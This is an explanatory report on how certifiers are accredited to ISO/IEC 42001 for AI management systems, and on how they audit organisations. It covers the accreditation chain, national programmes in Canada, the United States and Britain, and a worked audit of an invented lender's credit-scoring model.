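# Accredited certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

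## The standard, the certifier and the body that checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, and covers the AI management system (AIMS), which is the set of policies, roles, processes and controls by which an organisation governs that AI. National bodies have since reissued the text with later dates. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024), for instance, is identical to the 2023 original.

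An organisation can follow the standard without being certified. To convince outsiders that it does, it can hire a certifier, a firm that audits its management system and issues a certificate if the system meets the standard. But the organisation pays the certifier, which may be lenient to keep the client. National accreditation bodies therefore check whether certifiers are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies could be lax too, so they examine one another under an international agreement.

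### The chain from the top

That agreement now belongs to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), an association of accreditation bodies registered in New Zealand. Global ACI took over from two organisations on 1 January 2026, according to its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) had dealt with the accreditation of certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) with that of laboratories and inspection bodies. Both still exist formally, largely to protect their trademarks.

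Members of Global ACI's multilateral recognition arrangement accept one another's accreditations as equally reliable. To join, an accreditation body must pass a peer evaluation, in which staff from other accreditation bodies assess it against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Regional groups continue to support these evaluations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

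For example, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation requires a new applicant to have run its own accreditation programme for at least three years, including one full cycle from application to re-accreditation (APAC, 2026). The applicant must also have accredited at least two bodies in each field for which it seeks recognition. Evaluators read its documents, visit its offices and watch its assessors at work. They record a nonconformity where the applicant misses a requirement, and a comment where it meets the requirement but could do better. The applicant pays for the evaluators' flights and hotels but not for their time. The reports are confidential, with limited exceptions, so outsiders normally learn the result but not the findings.

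Accreditation bodies assess certifiers. They include the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The basic standard for certifiers is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the audit and certification of management systems of any kind. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has supplemented it with requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025). The certifier audits the organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and the organisation manages its own AI.

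| Under examination | Examiner | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Certifier | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Organisation's management system | Certifier | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| AI system | The organisation itself | Criteria it sets under ISO/IEC 42001 |

Only the bottom row is about an AI system as such, and there the examiner is the company that develops, provides or uses it.

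### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as in ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) lists the headings of the early clauses, and iTeh Standards' catalogue summary, *Information technology*, outlines the later ones.

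- **Context (clause 4).** The organisation works out its circumstances, whose expectations it has to meet, and which activities the management system covers.
- **Leadership (clause 5).** Top management commits itself, adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Planning (clause 6).** The organisation assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them, and plans how it will assess the effects of its AI systems on people.
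- **Support (clause 7).** It provides resources and competent staff, and keeps the necessary documents.
- **Operation (clause 8).** It carries out the plans.
- **Evaluation (clause 9).** It monitors results, audits itself and puts the findings before management.
- **Improvement (clause 10).** It corrects failures and their causes.

Two assessments are the main AI-specific parts of the standard. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation sets criteria for the risk it will accept, then identifies and ranks its risks. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the AI system impact assessment as an evaluation of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. An error that does little harm to the company can seriously harm the person affected, so the organisation has to take the results of the impact assessment into account when it assesses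 risk. The organisation carries out both assessments more than once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists them again under operation in a comparison between the standard's final draft and its own risk framework.

After ranking its risks, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. Annex A of the standard offers a reference set of 38, grouped under nine objectives. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* gives three controls on AI policies, two on internal organisation, five on resources, four on assessing impacts, nine on the AI system life cycle, five on data, four on information for interested parties, three on the use of AI and three on relations with suppliers and customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the same total.

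The 38 controls in Annex A are not compulsory. According to Konfirmity's *ISO 42001 Controls*, a software vendor's guide, clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation first to decide which controls its risks call for, then to compare them with Annex A to check for any it has overlooked. It may also add controls of its own.

The organisation records the outcome in the statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies or excludes, with reasons. Every certificate cites a specific version of this statement. Two companies can therefore hold certificates to the same standard while applying different controls, and a reader who has seen only the certificates cannot tell whether the controls differ.

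### From a risk to a record

Calder Finance, an invented lender, decides on personal loans using a credit-scoring model that its own staff built. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and Calder refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

During the risk assessment, staff notice that the training data include very few self-employed borrowers. Annex C of the standard lists machine learning as a source of risk, as the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows, and sparse training data is a common example. Staff record in the register, as risk 14, that the model may overestimate how likely self-employed borrowers are to default, which would lead Calder to turn away people who would have repaid. Calder would lose some interest, but the impact assessment identifies more serious harms. A plumber might be unable to replace the van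 he works from, and self-employed people as a group might have poorer access to credit. Calder rates the risk as high.

It picks two controls. One comes from the data area of Annex A: Calder sets a minimum number of self-employed borrowers for any training set. The other comes from the life cycle area and concerns monitoring. Every quarter an analyst compares the default rate that the model predicted for self-employed borrowers with the rate that followed, and a gap of more than two percentage points triggers a review. (The comparison covers only people who got a loan. Calder never learns how the refused applicants would have paid, and a sharp auditor might ask what it does about that.)

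The statement of applicability now lists both controls as applied, with risk 14 as the reason. Exclusions need reasons too. If Calder left out the control on suppliers because it built the model itself, an auditor who knew that a credit bureau provides half of the model's inputs would not be convinced.

The auditor follows the register to the statement and then to the quarterly reports. Suppose the spring report shows a predicted default rate of 9% and an actual rate of 5%. The auditor looks for evidence that the review took place, and evidence of who made the decision and what changed afterwards. The four-point gap does not by itself count against the management system. But if the summer report does not exist, the auditor has grounds for a nonconformity (a recorded failure to meet a requirement), because Calder has not carried out its own control. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*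 lists typical evidence that fits this case: model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose and performance), records of where data came from, impact assessments and logs of human oversight.

Calder set the two-point limit itself. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no figure for acceptable error in a credit model or any other model. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the standard "light on detail". An auditor can object that Calder has no reasoning behind its limit, but can't replace it with a number from the standard.

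### Companies, products and people

If Calder passes, it holds a certification, and its certifier may hold an accreditation. Companies and journalists often mix up the two words, so a lender or software firm that calls itself "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" almost always means that it holds a certification.

No one has certified the credit-scoring model either. ANSI states that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover products or services. Product certifiers work under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and assess products against product requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) allows for schemes that combine a product certificate for an AI system with a management system certificate for the organisation that uses it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supplies only the second of these.

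Individuals can also be certified, under ISO/IEC 17024. IAF's *Scopes* lists a recognised scheme for management system auditors under the certification of persons. A certificate of this kind is evidence of one auditor's competence. It does not make the auditor's employer an accredited certifier, and it is not evidence about the companies the auditor visits.

### Certificates without accreditation

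ISO/IEC 42001 does not require auditors to be accredited, so anyone can buy the standard, audit a client against it and issue a certificate. In the first months after publication, there was little alternative to unaccredited certification because accreditation bodies still had to build their programmes and process the first applications. The certifier BSI (2025) later warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI audit services. BSI was announcing its own accreditation at the time and competes with the firms it warned about, but the lack of checks is real.

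An unaccredited certifier may do excellent work, but an outsider has only its word for that. Accreditation means that assessors who do not depend on the client's fee have examined the certifier's procedures and its auditors' competence, and have watched it carry out audits.

Accreditation also brings enforceable rules on conflicts of interest. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces one of them in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier may not sell consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management to the clients it certifies against ISO/IEC 42001. Without such a rule, a firm could write Calder's AI procedures and later approve them as the certifier.

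### Recognition across borders

Mutual recognition is meant to spare companies from getting a new certificate in every country where they sell. Its usefulness for AI depends on whether it covers only a "main scope" or also a "sub-scope", a distinction Global ACI took over from IAF. Under a main scope, accreditation bodies recognise each other's work on a whole type of activity, such as management system certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1. IAF described main-scope certificates as "equally reliable" because the certifiers meet the same general standard. A sub-scope covers a particular subject and adds the standard that certified organisations must meet and, usually, another for their certifiers, so certificates within it count as "equivalent".

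The main scope covering ISO/IEC 42001 was in place from the start, but there was no global sub-scope for the standard. IAF's final list has sub-scopes for information security, anti-bribery and a dozen or so other management systems, but none for AI. In Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), members agreed to carry over the scopes on IAF's and ILAC's websites as of 31 December 2025, so the new arrangement also began without an AI sub-scope. Members can add sub-scopes, as they did for anti-bribery and compliance management in December 2024 (IAF, 2025).

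The Asia-Pacific group moved sooner. Its procedures of 12 September 2025 still marked AI management systems as waiting for ISO/IEC 42006, which had come out in July. Eight days later, APAC (2025) issued a list of endorsed standards that included both ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 42001. The listing lets an accreditation body seek recognition for AI, but it does not mean that any particular body has obtained it. ANAB belongs to both the global and the Asia-Pacific arrangements, but its *International Recognition* page, current in mid-2026, lists no AI sub-scope under either.

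No peer evaluation has yet led to recognition of ANAB's AI programme in particular, so a certificate from an ANAB-accredited certifier relies for acceptance abroad on the general recognition of ANAB's work with management systems. This may be one reason for a certifier to seek several accreditations for the same standard. BSI (2026) announced its third in March 2026, from ANAB, after those from UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body. The preferences of customers in each country could explain this just as well.

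A buyer cannot rely on the logo on a certificate alone. Global ACI has designed a new recognition mark, but its members paused its introduction in April 2026, according to UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), and the old IAF mark may remain in use until 2029 or later. Contract wording is a better safeguard. Global ACI's model clause calls for certificates from bodies accredited by a signatory to its arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Without those last words, the clause could be met by accreditation from a signatory whose recognition covers management systems in general but not AI.

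## How Canada, the United States and Britain began accrediting certifiers

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) sets out how a certifier in the United States earns accreditation to audit against any management system standard. A separate document, Accreditation Rule 59, applies to the AI programme.

### Earning accreditation

Applying to ANAB takes four steps. The certifier first pays a non-refundable fee and submits evidence that it meets several of the main requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1. It then buys an application for a particular standard, completes it and uploads more evidence. ANAB checks that it has assessors who know the standard, announces the application on its website and takes public comments for 30 days. A certifier that ANAB already accredits in another field, such as information security, has to repeat the procedure for AI.

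An assessor then compares the certifier's written procedures with the accreditation requirements. In India, NABCB uses its checklist to do this. The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column, and the assessors complete the rest.

The office assessment tests whether the certifier follows its procedures. Beforehand, the certifier must audit itself and take at least one client from application to a draft certificate. It does this work before ANAB has accredited it, and can't yet put ANAB's symbol on the certificate.

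The next step is the witnessed audit, in which ANAB's assessors watch the certifier carry out both the preliminary review (stage 1) and the full audit (stage 2) of a client, preferably at the same organisation. ANAB sends as many assessors as the certifier sends auditors, not counting technical experts. The assessors judge the audit team, but the client has to let them in. If Calder Finance, the invented lender, refused, its certifier would have to remove ANAB's symbol from Calder's certificate or withdraw the certificate. Calder could not avoid this by switching to another ANAB-accredited certifier.

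The assessors make a recommendation, and a subcommittee decides whether to accredit the certifier. The subcommittee receives the file once the certifier has dealt with every nonconformity, and it can attach conditions to the accreditation. If it refuses, the certifier can appeal only on the ground that ANAB did not follow its own procedures.

Accreditation lasts up to five years. ANAB normally assesses a certifier's office and watches audits under each standard every year, unless the programme's rule sets another frequency. It can monitor more closely when complaints accumulate or when the certifier's business grows quickly, as may well happen in a new market like AI.

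Accreditation does not automatically cover certificates that a certifier issued earlier. Clients whose audits ANAB witnessed can receive an accredited certificate immediately. Others normally wait until they pass a surveillance or recertification audit after the accreditation date, and the certifier cannot backdate the new certificate.

### The Canadian pilot

Canadian experts proposed an international standard for AI management systems in 2020, and the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) built its accreditation programme while the standard was still being drafted. SCC ran a pilot to learn how the draft would work in practice, and describes it in its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024).

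The accounting firm EY acted as the certifier and ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, as the client. ATB first completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government questionnaire that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures taken against them. EY then turned the draft standard into a list of specific controls and documents, compared ATB's practices with the list and identified gaps. ATB then completed the questionnaire again.

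ATB's risk mitigation score rose, and SCC concluded that the pilot had shown "a potential link" between certification and a better ability to find and reduce AI risks. The evidence for even a potential link is thin. The pilot covered one organisation and had no control group, and ATB said it was constantly improving its governance, so its score might have risen anyway. SCC left the scores out of the public report and offers the detailed results on request, so a reader of the report can't tell how large the rise was. The questionnaire also gives credit for mitigation measures, which the standard calls for. Adopting the standard should therefore raise a company's score almost automatically, whether or not its models treat customers any better.

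The before-and-after comparison also mixes the effect of the standard with the effect of EY's advice. EY identified controls that would help guide ATB towards compliance, while SCC acknowledges that a certifier would normally only assess. The pilot still has some value, since its main purpose was to find out where the draft was hard to apply.

The hardest problem for both EY and ATB was finding every AI model in use. Staff outside the usual technical teams build models, download open-source tools and buy software from vendors, and ordinary business software increasingly includes AI. An auditor can sample only the models that the client knows about. A model missing from the inventory is also left out of the risk assessment and the controls, so an incomplete list can make a management system look better than it is.

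Even when ATB knew about a vendor's model and had policies for managing its risks, it could not be sure that the vendor developed its AI responsibly. Vendors may refuse contract terms that the controls call for. The two companies also struggled with the words "organization" and "bias", whose meaning affects what an auditor has to check. The Canadian committee reported this to the international drafters, but the final standard did not incorporate the feedback. SCC now looks to training and a companion standard on AI terminology for clarification.

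A company may have years of practice in managing classical AI, such as credit-scoring models, and very little in managing generative AI. The pilot did not settle how an auditor should weigh the two when deciding on a single certificate, and the Standards Council of Canada left that question to later guidance.

Separately, the Responsible AI Institute, which develops assessment schemes for AI systems, examined an ATB recommender system that ATB had chosen because it affects customers directly. Unlike EY, the institute could not coach the company it was assessing, but it had no formal auditor. The main result was a better questionnaire, after the institute dropped or changed about five of roughly 100 questions. ATB found it difficult to tell the requirements for the organisation from those for the system.

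SCC used the pilot to set its expectations for auditors' competence and for witnessed audits. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, an account from SCC's own communications staff, reports that because ISO/IEC 42001 is general, SCC recommends pairing it in higher-risk settings with sector-specific schemes that contain testable criteria. By September 2025 SCC had accredited its first certifier for the standard, MHM Advisory, and more applicants were waiting.

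### The American programme

ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024, a month after the standard came out. According to ANSI, fifteen certifiers had applied before any had completed the process. Schellman (2024), an American audit firm, announced on 24 September that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited.

A-LIGN (2024) followed, announcing its accreditation in October. It had already issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in September, to an AI video company.

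More certifiers gained accreditation over the next year and a half. SGS announced its accreditation in April 2025 (*New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001*, 2025), DEKRA in November 2025 (*New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*), DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026) and BSI in March 2026. Aprio's accreditation took effect on 24 April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). Perry Johnson Registrars and Sensiba have also announced theirs.

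That makes at least nine, and the true number may be higher because a certifier need not publicise its accreditation. Readers can check a particular firm in ANAB's online directory. In late September 2026 ANAB listed four further applicants for ISO/IEC 42001: ARES International Certification of Taiwan, CBIZ Security & Compliance, ControlCase Assessments and TÜV SÜD America.

ControlCase had applied on 31 March 2025. ANAB may drop an application that has not succeeded within a year, but the same list includes one from Peru, made in December 2019 for an environmental standard, so ANAB evidently doesn't always do this. A long wait doesn't prove that a certifier failed its assessment, because it may have no client ready for ANAB to observe.

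### The British programme

UKAS invited certifiers to join a pilot in 2024 and received eight applications. According to its *Pilot accreditation update*, UKAS had not yet decided what its own assessors needed to know about AI, how they should assess applicants, or how to define the fields in which a certifier could work. It planned to begin assessments that autumn.

UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* closed on 30 June 2025. Applicants had to state how many unaccredited certificates they had already issued, and in which countries. UKAS also asked to see sample certificates to help it develop its approach to scopes.

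By September 2025 seven certifiers were close to finishing: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK. Another twelve had applications in progress. UKAS was watching audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India, so the British programme already covered work done largely for an international market.

UKAS accredited BSI first, after assessments that continued beyond the pilot stage. BSI announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025 and described itself as the first certifier "in the world" accredited by UKAS, which is easy to misread as the first accredited by any body. Schellman had held ANAB's accreditation for more than a year, and BSI and the Norwegian certifier DNV already had accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA. DNV's first client with an accredited certificate was the IT company Cognizant.

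UKAS has since closed the pilot and handed assessments to its regular operations team, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. UKAS still accepts applications, and its website lists the accredited certifiers.

### Working from drafts

Many of these first assessments took place before the standard for AI certifiers was finished. That standard, ISO/IEC 42006, was published on 7 July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. By then ANAB had accredited at least three certifiers. Singapore had also opened an accreditation programme (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme (AIMS)*, 2025).

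Accreditation bodies already had the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 but had to find AI-specific criteria elsewhere. ANSI listed ANAB's criteria as Accreditation Rule 59 and a 2023 draft of ISO/IEC 42006. SCC also used a draft to assess MHM Advisory, and drew on the pilot. UKAS hired specialists and set up a technical advisory committee to define good certification of AI management systems.

The missing requirements mostly concerned auditors' competence. An experienced information security auditor may know little about training data or model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, says specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new. Until July 2025, each accreditation body had to decide how much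 AI knowledge auditors needed or rely on a draft that might still change.

The published standard, ISO/IEC 42006, gave the accreditation bodies a common text. SCC began moving MHM Advisory to the final version and now assesses new applicants against it from the start. ANAB had already prepared certifiers with notice 544 in its *Heads Up for Management Systems*, which covered the final draft. UKAS now lists the standard among its criteria, and NABCB prints the added requirements in red.

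An accreditation from 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of a certifier's competence in AI than one granted under the final standard, at least until the accreditation body has checked the certifier against that standard. The general parts of the assessment, such as the checks on impartiality, did not depend on the final standard.

### Choosing an accreditation body

Many certifiers apply for accreditation abroad. DQS, a German firm, has an American accreditation. UKAS's first group includes an Intertek company, and JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, announced its accreditation of another, Intertek SAI Global, in *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*. ANAB also has an American competitor, the International Accreditation Service (IAS), which promoted accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in its *MSCB Newsletter* (2025).

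Certifiers pay the accreditation bodies that assess them, so a body that is slow or strict may lose business to one that is quick or lenient. Accreditation is supposed to control the same conflict of interest between certifiers and their own clients. The choice of accreditation body can matter. Schellman had ANAB's accreditation in September 2024 and was still completing UKAS's process a year later. It is unclear from the dates alone whether UKAS was more demanding or just started later and had more to set up.

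Shared rules limit how lenient accreditation bodies can be. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents* lists international rules on witnessing audits and on sanctions. IAS also refers to the international documents, and its assessors observe audits (IAS, 2021). Peer evaluation gives accreditation bodies a reason to apply these rules properly. ANAB also tells other accreditation bodies when a client refuses a witnessed audit, which makes it harder for the client to find a more lenient one.

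Holding several accreditations, as BSI does, could make a certifier more careful, since more outsiders watch its audits and one team may notice a fault that another misses. But three accreditations do not necessarily involve three full assessments, because ANAB may accept another accreditation body's office assessments and witnessed audits in place of its own, or shorten its own. ANAB remains responsible for the result, and the arrangement spares certifiers needless repetition, but the second accreditation then adds less assurance than it seems to. A buyer considering BSI's three accreditations could ask how many AI audits each accreditation body witnessed itself.

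Outsiders have little other evidence. ANAB publishes suspensions and withdrawals, but its assessors must keep what they learn about a certifier confidential, so outsiders can't compare how many faults ANAB, IAS and UKAS find in similar certifiers. Competition between accreditation bodies probably posed a greater risk before July 2025, when they could differ on what an AI auditor had to know. ISO/IEC 42006 now gives them less room to differ in their written requirements, so any leniency is more likely to lie in what their assessors accept during a witnessed audit.

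## How an accredited certifier audits an organisation

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the order of the steps in an audit, from the client's application to a new full audit in the third year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI at most of these steps, and NABCB's checklist reproduces the clauses of both standards. The example client is again Calder Finance, the invented lender.

### Application and scope

Calder tells the certifier what it wants certified, where it operates, what it outsources and which legal obligations apply to it. It must also say whether a consultant helped with the management system and, if so, name them. NSAI's *Request For Quotation*, the application form of Ireland's national standards body, also asks whether the company produces, provides or uses AI and how many people work on it. The certifier can reject the application but must give reasons.

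The client proposes the scope of certification, which can be small. A single department can count as the organisation, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. One sample scope in ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) covers a single hosted platform that checks and reports sales and marketing data, and only for the operations managers who use it. A company with that certificate could run dozens of other AI systems that no auditor has examined.

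Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client's risk assessment must also cover connections to anything outside the scope, such as shared databases or outsourced work. Calder therefore could not easily get certification for the team that builds its credit-scoring model while leaving out the loan officers who act on the scores. But these rules don't oblige it to include a separate fraud-detection model. Calder may not advertise the certificate as covering more than it does, but a reader who wants to know what was left out has to compare the scope with what the company sells and uses.

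A model can also be missing because the company has lost track of it, as ATB and EY found in the Canadian pilot. The certifier has to confirm that the risk assessment covers the full scope. An auditor can compare the company's list of models with its software invoices, or ask staff outside the technical teams what tools they use, but the whole audit lasts only a few days.

### The audit team

Each auditor needs university-level education or training and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. At least one year of work must relate to AI systems. The auditor also needs 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. In the past five years, the auditor must have completed ten audit days or three full management system audits, supervised by someone more experienced. Those audits can be about quality or information security, so a qualified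 auditor may never have audited an AI management system.

One year is little experience, and a year spent on image recognition is poor preparation for judging a credit model. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this mainly by setting requirements for the team as a whole. Every auditor must know the basic concepts of AI and the life cycle of AI systems. Together, the auditors must also understand machine learning, bias, impact assessment and all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. The team must be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible. The certifier can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert can't act as an auditor.

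Each certifier decides how deep this knowledge has to go. Two accredited certifiers can therefore send teams with quite different levels of expertise to similar clients, unless their accreditation bodies object.

Team leaders must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits. They must have done so under an auditor who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have met this condition in 2025, so a temporary rule lets three information security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 count instead, for up to two years after the year of publication. The draft Japanese edition, JSA's *情報技術－人工知能－ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, keeps the technical content of ISO/IEC 42006 unchanged and counts the two years from 2026, so the rule lasts until the end of 2027.

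Until then, the person leading Calder's audit may never have taken part in an AI audit before. Experience with information security audits partly carries over, because those audits also work from a risk assessment and a statement of applicability.

### Consulting, internal audits and outsourcing

The certifier may not take other paid work from Calder that would compromise its judgement. Besides the ban on management system consulting, it may not carry out Calder's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. This is because the certifier later has to judge how well Calder audited itself. A certifier that has done internal audits for a company normally has to wait two years before certifying the same system. The same period applies to individual auditors who have advised the client.

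A certifier may look at a company before the audit only to settle the scope and find out whether the company is ready. It may not recommend solutions or use the visit to justify a shorter audit. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a brochure from the firm's Swiss certification business, advertises a "pre-audit" that identifies gaps, as well as AI risk assessments and ethical guidance. If KPMG were certifying Calder, it could report that Calder has no procedure for retiring old models, but it could not tell Calder which procedure to adopt, because that would be consulting.

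ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids certifiers to outsource AI audits to other firms, which the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, allows under certain conditions. Certifiers may still use freelance auditors, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not treat a contract with an individual as outsourcing.

Calder still pays the certifier for the audit, and a certifier that fails Calder may lose three years of income to a competitor. But the certifier also has reasons to be careful, because it must show its accreditation body that financial pressure does not affect its decisions, and it must carry insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover.

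### How long the audit takes

Audits that take more auditor days cost more, so a certifier could win clients by offering a shorter one. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 limits this with a table of starting times, based on the client's role and the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. An auditor day is eight hours, so two auditors working for six days count as twelve auditor days. Sensiba, an American certifier, publishes part of the table, and its figures match those in the Japanese edition.

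| People involved in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 100 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 28 days | 18.5 days | 37.5 days |

Providers and users get about two-thirds of the audit time that a producer gets, and clients with several roles get about a third more than a producer. Audit time grows far more slowly than headcount. The table allows five hours per person for a producer with eight people, but only about 80 seconds per person for one with 10,000. Auditors don't need to meet everyone, but they see a much smaller share of the work in a large company.

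Sensiba departs from the annex in two ways. It puts AI developers in the same column as providers, which has fewer days than the column for producers. The annex has no column for developers, and ISOQAR lists them as a type of producer. A developer with 100 relevant staff would need 8 days if classed as a provider and 12 if classed as a producer. Sensiba also tells clients to count outside vendors, but the annex excludes external service providers and includes only contractors who work under the client's control.

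Clients have a reason to keep the count low, since an eleventh person adds a day to a producer's audit. Sensiba warns that companies often forget to count support teams such as IT and legal. The certifier must record its justification for the audit time, which it can revise after stage 1.

The certifier starts from the table but must also take account of five factors: how many regulatory frameworks apply, how many AI systems are in scope, how many of these are high-risk or serve sensitive purposes, how many third-party agreements there are, and how many controls the statement of applicability contains. Under one method the standard offers as guidance, each further regulatory framework adds a day, each high-risk system adds between half a day and two days, and each control beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 adds a tenth of a day.

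The standard works through three examples of this method, and in none of them does risk to people add any time:

- An AI producer in the car industry has 125 relevant staff, which gives 12 days. A second regulatory framework adds 1 day and two extra controls add 0.2, for a total of 13.2.
- An employer uses AI to track the hours and efficiency of all its 10,500 workers. With 427 people involved in the life cycle it starts at 11 days, and a second regulatory framework brings it to 12. The standard acknowledges that the system affects personal rights but treats one sensitive purpose as already covered by the starting time.
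- A medical device company with five relevant staff and several roles starts at 6.5 days. Two further frameworks, a second type of AI, eight supplier contracts and five extra controls raise this to 10.3. The company's high-risk system adds nothing for being high-risk.

A certifier may be stricter than the examples. Suppose eight people at Calder build, run and check the credit-scoring model. Calder both produces and uses it, so the table gives 6.5 days. If the certifier adds a day because credit decisions can do serious harm, the audit takes 7.5 days.

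Under the annex, the certifier should treat the adjusted total as a minimum, but the adjustment can reduce the total. A second method multiplies the starting time by a factor based on graded answers about the business and its AI. NSAI uses this method, with percentages. Under this method, a client that applies fewer controls than the standard lists can get a shorter audit, and so may also pay less for auditors.

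Such reductions can become routine, as experience with other standards shows. In September 2024 European Accreditation considered a question about a certifier of IT service management systems. The rules allowed reductions of up to 30%, and the certifier had built a tool that gave the full 30% in 95% of cases. The tool added up so many grounds for reduction that even a complex client reached the limit.

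### Source code and raw data

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information because it is confidential. Examples in ISO/IEC 42006 include source code, raw data and records of how well controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without the withheld information. If it can't, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access.

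An auditor often does not need source code, because the audit concerns how Calder manages the model. Records of code reviews may be enough to show that the reviews took place. Raw data can matter more, because an auditor who cannot see the training data has to trust Calder's own count of the self-employed borrowers in it.

The standard doesn't list the information an auditor must see, so the certifier has to judge whether to proceed when a client withholds something, and refusing delays the certifier's fee. The certificate doesn't have to mention that anything was withheld.

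### Stage 1: design and readiness

In Stage 1, the auditors check whether the management system makes sense on paper and is ready for a full audit. They read Calder's AI policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit records, talk to senior managers, and check that the controls fit the risks. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for its clients, says this visit usually lasts two days.

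The auditors write a report listing anything likely to become a nonconformity in stage 2. Before stage 2, the certifier must review the report and confirm that the audit team has the right skills. If the auditors learn in stage 1 that Calder also uses a language model to read applicants' letters, the certifier may need a different auditor and more time. Calder can fix the problems between the stages, and serious ones can delay stage 2 or lead to its cancellation.

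### Stage 2: whether the system works

In stage 2 the auditors look for evidence that the system works and that the client follows its own policies. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. KPMG also checks controls in the client's technical environments. At Calder, an auditor might ask the analyst to explain the quarterly comparison of predicted and actual defaults, watch her run it, and then read last year's reports. If her explanation differs from the written procedure, the auditor can investigate why.

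The initial audit covers all the controls in scope, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, but auditors normally examine only a sample of the evidence for each control. Suppose a bank has 40 models and never assessed the impact of two of them. An auditor who picks five models at random has a 76% chance of missing both. Choosing the riskiest models instead helps only if the unassessed ones are among them. LRQA warns clients that an area without findings may still have problems. The audit report must carry a similar disclaimer, but outsiders normally see only the certificate.

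Calder also knows the dates and the plan in advance, which makes it easier to tidy up beforehand, and a guide from its own staff usually accompanies each auditor. Long runs of dated records offer some protection against this, but a new management system has few of them, so a first certificate can be based on a short history. AIQI Consortium says a company may be able to gain certification before its business is fully operational, if its procedures and governance are in place. LRQA expects at least one internal audit and one management review by stage 2.

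### Nonconformities and the decision

An auditor who finds a failure must tie it to a specific requirement and describe the evidence. Calder has to work out the cause and the remedy itself, because the auditor may not give advice on either.

LRQA classes a nonconformity as major if part of the system is missing or has failed, or if the evidence raises serious doubt about whether the system can do its job. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet had much effect. Skipping one quarterly report would probably be a minor nonconformity for Calder, but never having compared predicted and actual defaults should be a major one.

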